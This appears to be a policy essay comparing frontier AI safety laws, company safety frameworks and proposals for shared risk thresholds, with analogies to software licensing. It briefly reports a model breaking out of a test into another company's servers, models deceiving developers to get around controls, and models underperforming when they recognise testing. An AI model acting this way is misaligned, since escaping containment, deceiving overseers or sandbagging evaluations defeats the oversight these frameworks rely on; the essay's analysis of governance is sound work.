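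The definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. Suppose a model breaks out of a test and into another company's servers, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, and nobody is hurt. Under the EU code, the developer would have five days to report it if it counted as a serious cybersecurity breach. California's "critical safety incident" requires physical injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If the model found a hole in the test's defences without deceiving its developer, the developer might not have to report it to California. New York uses the same definition, so its shorter deadline would make no difference.

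### Agreement on how to govern, disagreement on what

The CSIS report compares nine texts: six state bills, the safety chapter of the EU code, the Seoul commitments and Anthropic's proposal for legislation. It finds that they agree on how to govern a model. All nine call for developers to write a safety framework, publish at least a version of it, assess a model's risks and take measures to reduce them.

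The frameworks differ in which models and risks they cover. The vetoed California bill would have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing power, while the current California and New York laws cover only developers. The EU code includes risks to fundamental rights, which no state bill does.

The laws also differ in the size of model they cover. The EU's main threshold is 10^25 operations and California's is 10^26. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI's estimates put only three models above 10^26 (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen more between the two thresholds, so the EU's covers about six times as many. CSIS concludes that California's law would in practice apply only to xAI and OpenAI, but this is too narrow, since Anthropic has published a framework to comply with it. Outsiders have to estimate how much computing power a company used, while companies know more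 about their own models.

A fixed size threshold can also miss a small but dangerous model. The EU's AI Office can designate such a model directly. An earlier draft of California's law would have let the attorney general propose covering smaller developers, but only with the legislature's approval. The final law instead has a state department recommend updates to the definitions each year.

The agreement among the nine texts is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the same people worked on them. Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher, supported California's vetoed bill and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Rishi Bommasani, one of the researchers who scored the White House commitments, helped lead another of the EU working groups and co-wrote the report that shaped California's law. The same few AI companies lobbied or advised in each place. CSIS calls this "coevolution" and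 describes the measures with the most support as a minimum that everyone involved could accept.

That minimum is mostly about disclosure. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding software vulnerabilities. This was consistent with the Seoul commitments, but CSIS points out that no authority could have forced Anthropic to do it. New York's original ban on releasing high-risk models might have done so, but legislators removed it.

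The state laws also do little to make thresholds comparable. California requires a large developer to describe how it defines and assesses thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's cyber thresholds are very different, but both would satisfy that rule, and a regulator would still struggle to compare the results.

### Two documents per company

OpenAI responded to the new laws by adding a document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on May 28, 2026. It serves as OpenAI's framework under California's law and as the public summary of its framework under the EU code. OpenAI also kept its older Preparedness Framework, which it still calls the foundation of its approach.

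OpenAI's new document uses the states' figures. It defines systemic risk as including a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage or losses from one incident. California also counts serious injuries, so an accident that killed 10 people and seriously injured 45 would meet California's threshold but not OpenAI's. This probably makes little difference, because OpenAI also says the document covers every catastrophic risk as California defines it. The 2025 Preparedness Framework sets a much higher bar. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

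Most of the thresholds did not change. The top tier for cyberattacks in the new document closely follows the Preparedness Framework's Critical level, and the baseline for biological and chemical weapons is still the tools available in 2021. OpenAI has therefore applied a lower legal bar for harm to thresholds it wrote with a higher bar in mind.

The EU's broader list of risks led OpenAI to add a section on harmful manipulation, such as interfering in elections, to its new document. The Preparedness Framework does not treat manipulation as a main category. The new section has no tiers, and OpenAI has yet to say how much manipulation would be too much. It calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

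Anthropic had already made the same division between legal and voluntary commitments. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, announced in December 2025, covers California's law and other regulatory requirements. Anthropic described its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy that reflects its view of best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it.

The table compares the risks in each company's two documents, using version 3.4 of Anthropic's voluntary policy.

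| | Weapons | Cyberattacks | Loss of control and AI research | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Chemical and biological | Yes | AI self-improvement | No |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN, but tiers only for chemical and biological | Yes | Loss of control, including self-improvement | Yes, without tiers |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical and biological | No threshold | Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated research | No |
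| Anthropic, Frontier Compliance Framework | CBRN | Yes | Sabotage and loss of control | Not among the risks Anthropic lists |

The two compliance documents resemble each other more than the two voluntary ones do, most clearly on cyberattacks. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no threshold for cyberattacks, but its compliance framework has tiers for evaluating them. The law has therefore brought companies closer together on which risks they address.

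It has also given readers more documents to compare. Somebody who wants to know what Anthropic would do about a model that is good at hacking has to read its compliance framework, but its voluntary policy is the better guide on automated research. Each company can also revise one document without revising the other.

The two kinds of document also differ in legal force. California's law requires a large developer to comply with its published framework and, if it makes a material change, to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic argued that such rules stop companies from quietly abandoning commitments as competition intensifies. But the rules apply to the framework a company publishes to comply with the law, so they presumably would not have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pause commitment from the voluntary policy two months later. The law's ban on materially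 false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers any document, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

On balance, the second document is a step toward convergence, because it gives the state something to enforce and companies a common list of risks. But each company can keep its most ambitious promises in a document it is free to change. Splitting commitments this way would do less harm if each company stated which thresholds appear in both documents and which appear in only one.

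### Will federal law replace the state laws?

The Trump administration has tried to prevent states from regulating AI separately. In 2025 Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard". In it, he warned of "50 discordant State" standards, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override burdensome state laws.

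That warning is not very convincing for frontier AI safety. Three states have passed laws, and their definitions are nearly identical. California and New York can also each designate federal incident-reporting rules at least as strict as their own, and a developer can then meet the state's reporting duty by following them. A developer that chooses this option and breaks the federal rules also breaks the state law.

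Companies also want a national law, though not necessarily a weak one. Shortly before California's law took effect, Anthropic called for a federal transparency law to keep the rules consistent nationwide. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would require much the same things as the state laws. It would also block state laws on AI development for three years, which could prevent states from adding duties such as the Illinois audits.

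Meanwhile, the administration has acted on particular models without a general law. An executive order in June set up a voluntary system for giving the government access to models before release. CSIS reports that on June 12 the government used export controls to block non-citizens from accessing two of Anthropic's models, Mythos and Fable. That decision was not determined by California's definition of catastrophic risk or by a company's own thresholds.

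By December 2026 the main proposals in Congress had moved away from preemption. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, compared three of them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm others.

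None of the three is law, and none would override stronger state laws. If one passed, companies would probably have to meet its requirements as well as those of California, New York and Illinois. But a federal evaluator might be able to test different companies' models in the same way, which no state law now requires.

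## Could companies share a common minimum standard?

With existing tests, AI companies could agree on a common minimum standard for the risks from cyberattacks and automated AI research, but not yet for those from biological weapons. The standard would need a shared way of measuring whether companies meet it, because outsiders couldn't compare them otherwise. Any company could still set itself stricter rules.

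*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal. It is an attempt to turn the thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into something an outside auditor could check.

### Expected harm as a common unit

To compare OpenAI's capability-based cyber thresholds with Google DeepMind's harm-based one, Anterola and colleagues translate capabilities into harm. They divide cybercrime into ten pathways, each a type of attack by a type of attacker, and use the same formula for each:

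expected harm = number of attempts × probability of success × harm per success

The number of attempts is a yearly worldwide total, and harm per success is an average in dollars. For each pathway, an analyst subtracts the harm expected without AI from the harm expected with it, then adds up the differences. Without the subtraction, the analyst would blame the model for attacks that criminals would have carried out anyway.

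The paper shows how this works with illustrative figures for ransomware attacks on large companies. It assumes that anyone can go online and use a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

1. Without AI, criminals make 50,000 attempts a year. Half succeed, and each success does $4 million of damage. Expected harm is 50,000 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $100 billion.
2. With the model, there are 10% more attempts. Of these 5,000 extra attempts, 60% succeed, which adds 5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million, or $12 billion.
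3. The total with AI is $112 billion. Subtracting the original $100 billion leaves $12 billion a year of added harm.

This calculation counts only the extra attempts. If the criminals behind the original 50,000 also used the model and succeeded 60% of the time, the added harm would be $32 billion.

The 60% is Mythos Preview's success rate in ten attempts at a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, not its success rate against real companies. The paper also estimates the success rate by multiplying the probabilities for each stage of an attack, which gives 8.4%. Using that figure would reduce the added harm from $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the gap but don't resolve it.

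### How release conditions change the result

A model can do more or less harm depending on who can use it. Anterola and colleagues therefore multiply the added harm by a factor that varies with how the model is released, with ordinary public access set at 1.

| Who can use the model | Multiplier for the ransomware example | Added harm in that example, per year | Added harm across all ten pathways, per year |
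|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone, with downloadable weights | 2 | $24 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Anyone, through an online service | 1 | $12 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Anyone, through a service with safety filters | 0.55 | $6.6 billion | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.009 | $108 million | $320 million |
| The company's own staff | Almost 0 | Almost none | Under $10 million |

Downloadable weights get the highest multiplier because people can copy the model and remove its safeguards. When only vetted customers have access, the multiplier ranges from 0.001 for petty fraudsters to 0.09 for state hackers, who are better at posing as legitimate customers.

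The paper compares these totals with $1 billion a year, a figure taken from California's definition of catastrophic risk. To get below that figure, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows. But the law's figure is for a single incident, while most of the $67.9 billion comes from huge numbers of small crimes such as phishing. The paper puts the world's cybercrime losses without AI at $500 billion a year, so a 0.2% increase would add $1 billion.

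That makes the dollar test nearly useless for telling models apart. By the paper's estimate, public access to a model that never completed the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion, far above the limit.

Many of the inputs are also guesses. Anterola and colleagues chose the release multipliers and the number of extra attempts themselves, and they divided the $500 billion among the pathways by adjusting the figures until they added up. The $500 billion itself comes from other researchers, who gave a range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and the simulated attack results come from real tests. The estimate leaves out AI's help to defenders, although they calculate that about $18 billion would remain even if defences cancelled out all the added harm from low-skill attacks.

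The formula is more useful as a list of things to measure. For example, an auditor checking a claim that vetting makes a model safe would need to know how often impostors pass the vetting.

Adding up the pathways separately is another weakness, because one crime can lead to another, as when a stolen password lets in a ransomware gang. Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network, which handles this better because it links the probabilities of related events and updates them as evidence arrives. They agree that thresholds should be quantitative, so that people can tell when a model is approaching one.

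### Cyberattacks: a usable but uncertain floor

Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum standard for cyberattacks under which a model would need stronger safeguards once it could complete the whole simulated attack at least some of the time. This standard does not depend on the dollar figures. Every company would use the same software setup and the same limit of 100 million tokens. The limit is necessary because models succeed more often when they can process more text.

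In the paper's results, no model released before April 2026 completed the attack. That month, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten tries and Mythos Preview in six. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High and introduced the safeguards its framework requires. Anthropic had no cyber threshold, but it chose to withhold Mythos from general release. The proposed floor would have required both companies to act based on the same test.

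The rule needs a correction because it doesn't prevent one lucky run from deciding the result, as it was meant to. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, but with the type of interval the paper specifies, a single success in ten tries puts the lower end at about 0.25%. Requiring at least two or three successes would be simpler and safer.

The floor is also the lowest of several planned levels, and leading models have already passed it. The next levels cover models that can find software flaws without human help and break into well-protected systems from start to finish. OpenAI's Astra did much of this in August. The paper suggests a benchmark for finding flaws unaided but no score that would trigger safeguards, so the most urgent part of the standard is missing.

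### Biological weapons: too little evidence

For biological weapons, the formula counts casualties instead of dollars and calculates the probability of success by multiplying the probabilities for six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Anterola and colleagues do not fill in the numbers. Researchers can check cybercrime estimates against thousands of real cases, but sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that there are almost none to check against.

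The tests have gaps too. The paper found none that covers every stage, works for more than one company, and is still hard enough to distinguish between models. The closest were Anthropic's trials of how much a model helps experts. Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores by a factor of 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by a factor of 1.97, just short of the factor of 2 that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. Opus 4.6 then seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance. A model may also underperform if it recognises that it is being tested.

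The paper therefore describes what a floor might look like once better evidence exists. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage. The floor would apply if, even on cautious assumptions, the model raised the overall chance of success by a set factor, such as two. Only gains at the stages that need materials and practical skill would count, because those are the main obstacles. That restriction is questionable, since doubling the chance of success at any stage doubles the overall chance. A better reason for it is that models already help with planning about as much as the tests can detect.

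### Automated AI research: a speed limit

Anterola and colleagues measure automated AI research by how much it speeds up progress, because nobody can yet estimate the harm it might do. Their minimum threshold is progress five times faster than the past trend for three months.

They derived this from the companies' own thresholds. OpenAI's refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for "several months", and Anthropic's to double the normal rate for a year. If "several" means three, both amount to 12 extra months of progress, because three months at five times the normal rate yields 15 months' worth and a year at double the rate yields 24. Google DeepMind's threshold is only that progress must accelerate substantially, so it fits either.

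The paper measures progress with an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks. On Anthropic's version of this index, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. Two earlier Claude models give a past rate of about 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast as before, which is below the floor. The result is approximate because the past rate depends on only two models and the researchers read the scores off a chart.

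This is the easiest of the three floors to apply, but it detects acceleration only after it has happened and can't show whether AI caused it. The paper's answer to the second problem is persuasive: if AI is improving that fast, other dangers are growing too, whatever the cause.

### What international standards could add

Other industries have managed dangerous technology for decades, and their methods could fill some of these gaps. The Oxford-led paper *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) compares five AI companies' frameworks with international risk-management standards, including ISO 31000 (general), ISO/IEC 23894 (AI) and ISO 14971 (medical devices).

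| | Company frameworks | International standards |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to consider | Mostly a fixed list | A procedure for finding risks |
| When to act | Capability thresholds, mostly described in words | Criteria that take account of likelihood and severity |
| Safeguards | Specific to AI, such as misuse filters and gradual release | General methods, with checks on whether they work and how much risk remains |
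| Outside involvement | Some provide for testing by third parties | Seldom includes such testing |
| Revision | When the company decides | About every five years for ISO standards |

The frameworks specify what to do about a dangerous model but often don't explain why a threshold is where it is, or how a test score translates into a risk. The standards require such explanations but are abstract and were not written with today's general-purpose models in mind. Aviation, by contrast, has a numerical limit for the acceptable rate of catastrophic failures, which is less than one per billion flight hours.

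Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the two. Future standards should link each threshold to the likelihood and severity of harm, so that "high" means a similar level of risk for cyberattacks and for weapons. Companies should decide in advance which results would make them strengthen safeguards, withhold a model or stop developing it, and when to bring in outside experts. They should also assess the risk that remains after safeguards are in place.

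A common minimum standard will be hard to put into practice. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point to a lack of stable scientific consensus. They also warn that the many separate efforts to improve AI risk management could duplicate each other or add to confusion about which rules apply.

### Would a floor lower standards?

A shared minimum can become the most that companies do, because a company that exceeds it may find it hard to justify the extra cost. New York has already weakened its law to match California's. But companies can lower their safeguards even without a shared minimum, and some of their frameworks allow it when a rival is careless. That excuse would be harder to use if an auditor could confirm that the rival met a shared minimum. Publishing each company's test results, not just whether it passed, would also show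 which companies do more than the minimum requires.

There is better evidence that a floor would settle at the lowest common level. Anterola and colleagues call their measure for AI research a "minimum common denominator", and it is very permissive. A company could progress at four times the normal rate for a whole year without crossing it, although that would exceed Anthropic's standard of double the normal rate. Their cyber floor avoids this problem because they based it on what models could do, not on what companies had already accepted. A floor based on tests is therefore better than one based on a compromise between existing policies.

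A shared standard might also lock in today's list of risks, much as Weinberg feared that early agreement on software licenses had locked in their founders' concerns. The proposed floors cover only three risks and leave out harmful manipulation, for example, which Google DeepMind tracks. One solution is to require every company to look for new risks, as international standards do, and to add a floor for each one once a good test exists. The tests would also need to be replaced often. The simulated network attack went from no completions in February 2026 to six out of ten in April, so a review every five years would be far too slow.

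Besides a good threshold, a common minimum standard would have to cover how often companies test and how much margin they leave between a test result and the threshold. Companies vary on both, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A company that tests once a year could miss that a model had crossed the threshold, while another would catch it in a month.

### Who would set and revise it?

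The most likely candidate is a body that the largest companies are setting up themselves. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organisation that would examine leading AI models before release and could slow the industry if necessary (Constantin, 2026, *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*). It would be modelled on FINRA, which regulates American brokers. *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis Wants A New AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that companies would pay for the new body and experts would staff it, under government oversight.

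Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are now setting up a standards body without government oversight, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in September that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Li Jia reported on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that a White House plan for a joint public-private regulator stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

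The authority would set rules for outside testing and incident reports, and certify auditors. The plan leaves open who can join and whether the authority would run tests itself, as a centre in the US Commerce Department already does. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the authority's enforcement powers are also undecided. The authority would differ greatly from FINRA, which most American brokers must belong to by law and which a government agency supervises. An AI company could presumably leave the new authority, or never join.

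A body run by three companies could revise a minimum standard quickly, but it would be revising rules for its own founders. It would be better if the authority maintained the tests and a government decided what result is unacceptable. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the EU's code of practice or a successor to California's law could eventually make a minimum standard enforceable.

### Why would a company adopt it without a law?

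A company that already meets a common minimum standard gives up little by signing, and it gains some assurance that rivals won't undercut it. But the companies with the weakest safeguards, whose participation matters most, have the least reason to join.

Some companies may also like a floor because it burdens their competitors. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, reports that critics see the two companies' calls for standards as partly an attempt to shut out smaller rivals. Li describes a similar worry about developers of open models. These developers have particular reason for concern if a floor takes account of release conditions, because they can't limit a model to vetted customers after publishing its weights. Restricting release may be justified for a very dangerous model, but companies that sell access to closed models should not make that decision.

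Antitrust law could discourage even well-meant agreements, because competitors who jointly delay their products may be breaking the law. Mills describes a bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff that would create a narrow exemption for AI companies that share information about threats. Agreeing not to release a model goes further than sharing information, so the exemption might not cover it.

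A trusted label would give companies another reason to adopt a shared standard, as OSI approval gave license authors a reason to meet OSI's criteria. Certification by an AI standards body could have a similar effect if large customers or insurers required it.

Companies could also make a shared minimum standard partly enforceable themselves. California's law does not penalise a company for missing such a standard, but if a company included it in the framework it publishes under that law, the state could hold the company to it. The company could later remove the standard, but it could not do so secretly.

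## Would standard modules serve oversight better than a single standard?

Standard modules would probably serve oversight better than one standard for whole frameworks, but only if every company had to use the same text for some of them. A module is a separately defined part of a document, such as a test procedure or a definition of an incident, that any company can put in its own framework. Experience with licenses suggests that modules make documents easier to read and compare but do not make their terms consistent.

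Software developers have had a similar debate. Park argued in *License Proliferation* that "practically, we need only one license", which would set out the rules for copying, distributing and modifying software. One reader replied that a single license could not meet everyone's needs, and another pointed out that Creative Commons already had a modular system.

### Six licenses from four conditions

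Creative Commons, a nonprofit, publishes licenses for text, images, music and other works besides software. It builds them from four conditions:

- Attribution (BY): users must credit the author.
- ShareAlike (SA): anyone who shares an adaptation must use the same terms.
- NonCommercial (NC): users may not use the work commercially.
- NoDerivatives (ND): users may share only unaltered copies.

Creative Commons built its first licenses from four optional conditions, which allow 16 combinations. ShareAlike and NoDerivatives contradict each other, because one sets terms for sharing adaptations and the other forbids sharing them. Excluding the four combinations that contain both, and the one with no conditions, leaves 11. Creative Commons launched 11 licenses in late 2002 and cut them to six in version 2.0, according to its *Celebrating Freesound 2.0, retiring Sampling+ licenses* (2011). Few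 people had wanted the five licenses dropped in 2004, all of which lacked the attribution condition.

Anyone who knows the four conditions can understand all six Creative Commons licenses from their names, but people can't always combine works under different licenses. For example, a teacher can't publish a chapter that merges a history text under BY-SA with one under BY-NC-SA.

1. BY-SA requires the merged chapter to carry BY-SA, or a license that Creative Commons has approved as compatible. Anyone could then sell the chapter.
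2. BY-NC-SA requires the chapter to carry BY-NC-SA, which forbids selling it.
3. The teacher cannot meet both requirements, so they cannot share the chapter without permission from one of the authors or an exception in copyright law.

The teacher could print the texts side by side in a collection, each under its own license, as long as the collection was not for sale. The licenses conflict even though both contain the same ShareAlike condition. That condition requires adaptations to keep the whole license, so its effect differs between the two.

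The six licenses form 15 pairs, and according to the compatibility chart in Creative Commons' *4.4 Remixing CC-Licensed Work*, people can remix works together under only four of them. Nine of the other 11 pairs include a NoDerivatives license, which creators choose to prevent remixing. The remaining two pair BY-SA with a noncommercial license.

Creative Commons also tried licenses for special needs and later regretted it. It now lists ten retired licenses and tools, including the five from 2004. In 2007 it retired a license for developing countries and one for music sampling, when each made up about 0.01% of its licenses, according to Creative Commons' *Retiring standalone DevNations and one Sampling license* (2007). In 2010 two separate tools replaced a public-domain tool that had mixed two very different uses.

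Creative Commons retired Sampling+ and its noncommercial variant last, in 2011. Sampling+ allowed commercial use of a remix but only noncommercial sharing of the original. None of Creative Commons' standard machine-readable terms described this combination, so it had to invent a new one, which it later recognised as an early sign that the license was confusing. Sampling+ also banned most advertising uses, which made it incompatible with all six main licenses. Its only major user was Freesound, a library of nearly 120,000 sounds, whose founder had picked Creative Commons partly because its licenses were modular.

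Creative Commons could retire these licenses because it controlled the whole set, but works already under them kept their terms.

### Additions to the GPL

Copyright holders can add permissions to the GPL without writing a new license. GCC, the GNU Project's compiler, copies small pieces of its library code into the programs it compiles. Under the GPL alone, anyone who distributed such a program would have to put it under the GPL too. The Free Software Foundation has therefore always attached an exception to the library code that lets people distribute the compiled program on any terms.

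GCC's developers accumulated many differently worded license exceptions that gave the same basic permission. The Free Software Foundation's *GCC Runtime Library Exception Rationale and FAQ* explains that the foundation replaced them with a single text, partly to make legal reviews easier. The change took more than a year, and GNU Classpath, a set of Java libraries, kept its own exception.

Companies later used an added permission to soften one of the GPL's harshest terms. Under version 2, anyone who breaks the license loses their rights immediately and permanently. Version 3 restores a first-time violator's rights if they fix the problem within 30 days of receiving notice. It also restores the rights of anyone who stops the violation and hears nothing from the copyright holder for 60 days. But GitHub's *Effective regulation matters* points out that a project such as Linux would need every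 copyright holder's agreement to move to version 3, and some of them dislike other parts of that version.

In November 2017, Red Hat, IBM, Google and Facebook promised to apply only the termination terms of GPL version 3 to their own version 2 code. This promise became the GPL Cooperation Commitment. Red Hat's *GPL Initiative Grows Over 40%* reports that more than 60 organisations joined.

A company can make the promise only for its own copyrights, so another contributor to the same program may still sue a violator. Projects can adopt it too, but only for future contributions. The GPL Cooperation Commitment compares the promise to the exceptions, because it adds a permission and takes nothing away, so it can cover part of a program without causing a conflict. An added restriction would break version 2's ban on further restrictions.

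### Standard names for licenses

SPDX gives each common license and exception a short identifier, such as `MIT`, that programmers can put at the top of a file. The Linux Foundation's *SPDX License IDs* explains how to join identifiers with words such as AND, OR and WITH. A GPL version 2 project that adopts the Cooperation Commitment can write `GPL-2.0-only WITH GPL-CC-1.0`, so people and software can tell exactly which terms apply.

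Standard SPDX names have not reduced the number of licenses. *Version 2.2 of the License List Released* (Lovejoy, 2015) reported 306 licenses and 24 exceptions on the SPDX list. By February 2026 the list had 727 licenses, 32 of them deprecated, and 84 exceptions, according to spdx_expression's package documentation, *SPDX License List Data*. Many of the additions were older licenses that nobody had yet catalogued. When Fedora asked its package maintainers to use SPDX identifiers, they found so many unlisted licenses that they supplied most of the 40 additions in one release.

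SPDX's *Overview and License Inclusion Guidelines* states that the license list only standardises references and does not assess whether a license is suitable. A correct label can describe a combination that nobody may distribute. For example, `Apache-2.0 AND GPL-2.0-only` helps a lawyer spot the conflict between those licenses quickly, but somebody still has to rewrite the code or get permission.

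### What people chose when they could pick their own clauses

McDuff and colleagues tested modular licensing with a web tool for assembling Responsible AI Licenses. Each license contained ten mandatory clauses, and users could add any of 15 optional ones, which allows 32,768 combinations. Between March 2024 and May 2025, users created 308 licenses, not counting obvious tests.

About half of the users customised the clauses. The most popular optional clause, against deceiving others, appeared in 25% of licenses, and the least popular, against activities that risk death or bodily harm, in 13%. The average license had about 2.8 optional clauses. If the users who did not customise added none, those who did added about 5.5 each, and even the most popular clause appeared in only about half of their licenses.

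The figures for the generator don't support very well the "convergence on common clause configurations" that McDuff and colleagues see in their data. All 308 licenses share ten clauses because the tool required them, and no other clause came close to being chosen by every user.

Some clauses also overlap. One mandatory clause forbids using the model "for weaponry or warfare", yet 17% of licenses also had an optional clause against building military weapons. Two optional clauses deal with the risk of death or bodily harm. A reader who finds a clause in one license but not another might have to work out whether it makes any practical difference.

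The tool still made the licenses easier to compare. It gave each license an identifier and recorded the exact version of the template, so a reader can check which text was used. Someone who has read all 25 clauses won't find the ban on harassment worded differently in another license from the tool. But that clause is optional, so they still have to check whether each license includes it.

AI companies can choose freely from a set of standard modules if they only need to make their safety frameworks easier to read. But a regulator that also needs them to agree on what counts as dangerous has to make some modules mandatory.

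### Templates and crosswalks for safety frameworks

METR has written two example frameworks that companies can adapt. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is for a company with leading models. It takes most of its content from the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice and combines sample wording with blanks for the company to fill in. METR released it into the public domain. *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is for developers whose models are less advanced. Under it, they start with cheap tests and move on to stricter measures as their models approach dangerous capabilities.

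METR calls both documents illustrative and does not recommend them as they stand. They could save a small developer a lot of drafting, and frameworks with the same headings would be easier to compare. But the second template lets each company customise its details, so two companies could use it and still set very different thresholds.

Existing frameworks need another solution, such as a crosswalk, a table that maps one document's requirements onto another's. Comparing every pair of twelve frameworks takes 66 comparisons (12 × 11 ÷ 2), while mapping each one to the same reference takes only 12 mappings. When a company revises its framework, someone has to redo 11 comparisons or one mapping. A thirteenth framework would add 12 comparisons or one mapping.

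The EU code is a natural reference for comparing companies' safety frameworks. Its drafters say on artificialintelligenceact.eu that its safety chapter can be "a starting point for global standards". The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with the code's measures. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) also use the code as their reference in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*. Such comparisons go out of date, however, and the institute's table covers versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks that have since been replaced.

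A crosswalk can also hide the most important differences. One measure in the EU code requires safeguards that are "appropriate" and keep risks "acceptable". OpenAI and Google DeepMind could each list their cyber thresholds under that measure, although the two thresholds might classify the same model differently. A table of ticks would not show that difference, so the crosswalk would need to give each company's threshold, test and required safeguards.

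Indirect comparisons are less reliable too. If each mapping is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, both are right in only 81% of cases. A regulator could use a crosswalk to find likely differences and then compare the original texts on those points.

### Anchors and hooks

*Decoding AI Governance*, which the nonprofit Partnership on AI published with Microsoft, proposes a way to link laws, standards and voluntary commitments. It calls a document an "anchor" if others build on it, and a "hook" if it builds on an anchor. For example, the reporting framework of the G7's Hiroshima process can be an anchor for documents about risk management and a hook that connects to the transparency rules in the EU's AI Act.

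Researchers and officials discussed the proposal in April 2026 at a meeting of the Forum for Cooperation on AI. A summary published by the think tank Brookings, *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), reports that those who made the proposal think AI governance can be coherent without convergence if its documents are well connected. Most participants agreed that the number of documents was not a problem in itself. Some said the work of reconciling overlapping rules falls hardest on small organisations and public bodies.

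One suggestion was to map national frameworks to the G7's code of conduct and to two general guides to managing AI risk, the US standards agency NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. A company could then see that following one largely satisfies the others. This would reduce duplicate paperwork, but a regulator would learn little from it about capability thresholds. A company could meet nearly all the shared requirements and still lack the one rule that would have stopped it from releasing a dangerous model.

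Participants also warned of "anchor inflation". If people call too many documents foundational, the label stops helping anyone decide which to use. For example, mapping twelve frameworks to six references takes 72 mappings, more than the 66 comparisons needed to compare every pair of frameworks directly.

How far coherence among the documents can replace convergence on a single standard depends on why they differ. Participants thought most differences were about language and infrastructure rather than goals. If so, good crosswalks between the documents would solve most of the problem. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind also disagree about whether a model that is dangerously good at hacking needs safeguards against misuse before its release, and translating their terms will not resolve that disagreement.

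The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* goes further and treats fragmentation as a reality that companies must learn to work with. It is mainly about how organisations such as banks, drug laboratories and city governments adopt AI, and their different uses may well need different rules. The argument is weaker for the most capable models, because a model that escapes its test environment can harm people anywhere.

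One participant said that technical systems need to be interoperable, meaning they can exchange and use each other's information, while laws need only be compatible, meaning different rules can coexist. This suggests that safety frameworks should use the same format for test results and incident reports, even where companies' policies differ.

### A safety framework in six modules

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes frameworks as covering four subjects: how AI could cause a catastrophe, how the company gathers evidence about a model's abilities, which safeguards are adequate, and how the company makes sure it follows its own rules. A modular framework could divide these into six parts. The table shows how two invented companies might fill in each part for the risk of cyberattacks.

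| Module | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk definition | Common definition | Common definition |
| Threshold | Common minimum | Common minimum, plus a stricter threshold of its own |
| Tests | Common procedure | Common procedure, plus its own tests |
| Safeguards | Misuse filters and vetted customers | Gradual release and constant monitoring |
| Incident reports | Common form | Common form |
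| Audit | Common questions | Common questions, plus a review of its own tests |

Somebody comparing these companies can skip the risk definition and the incident form and concentrate on the other four modules.

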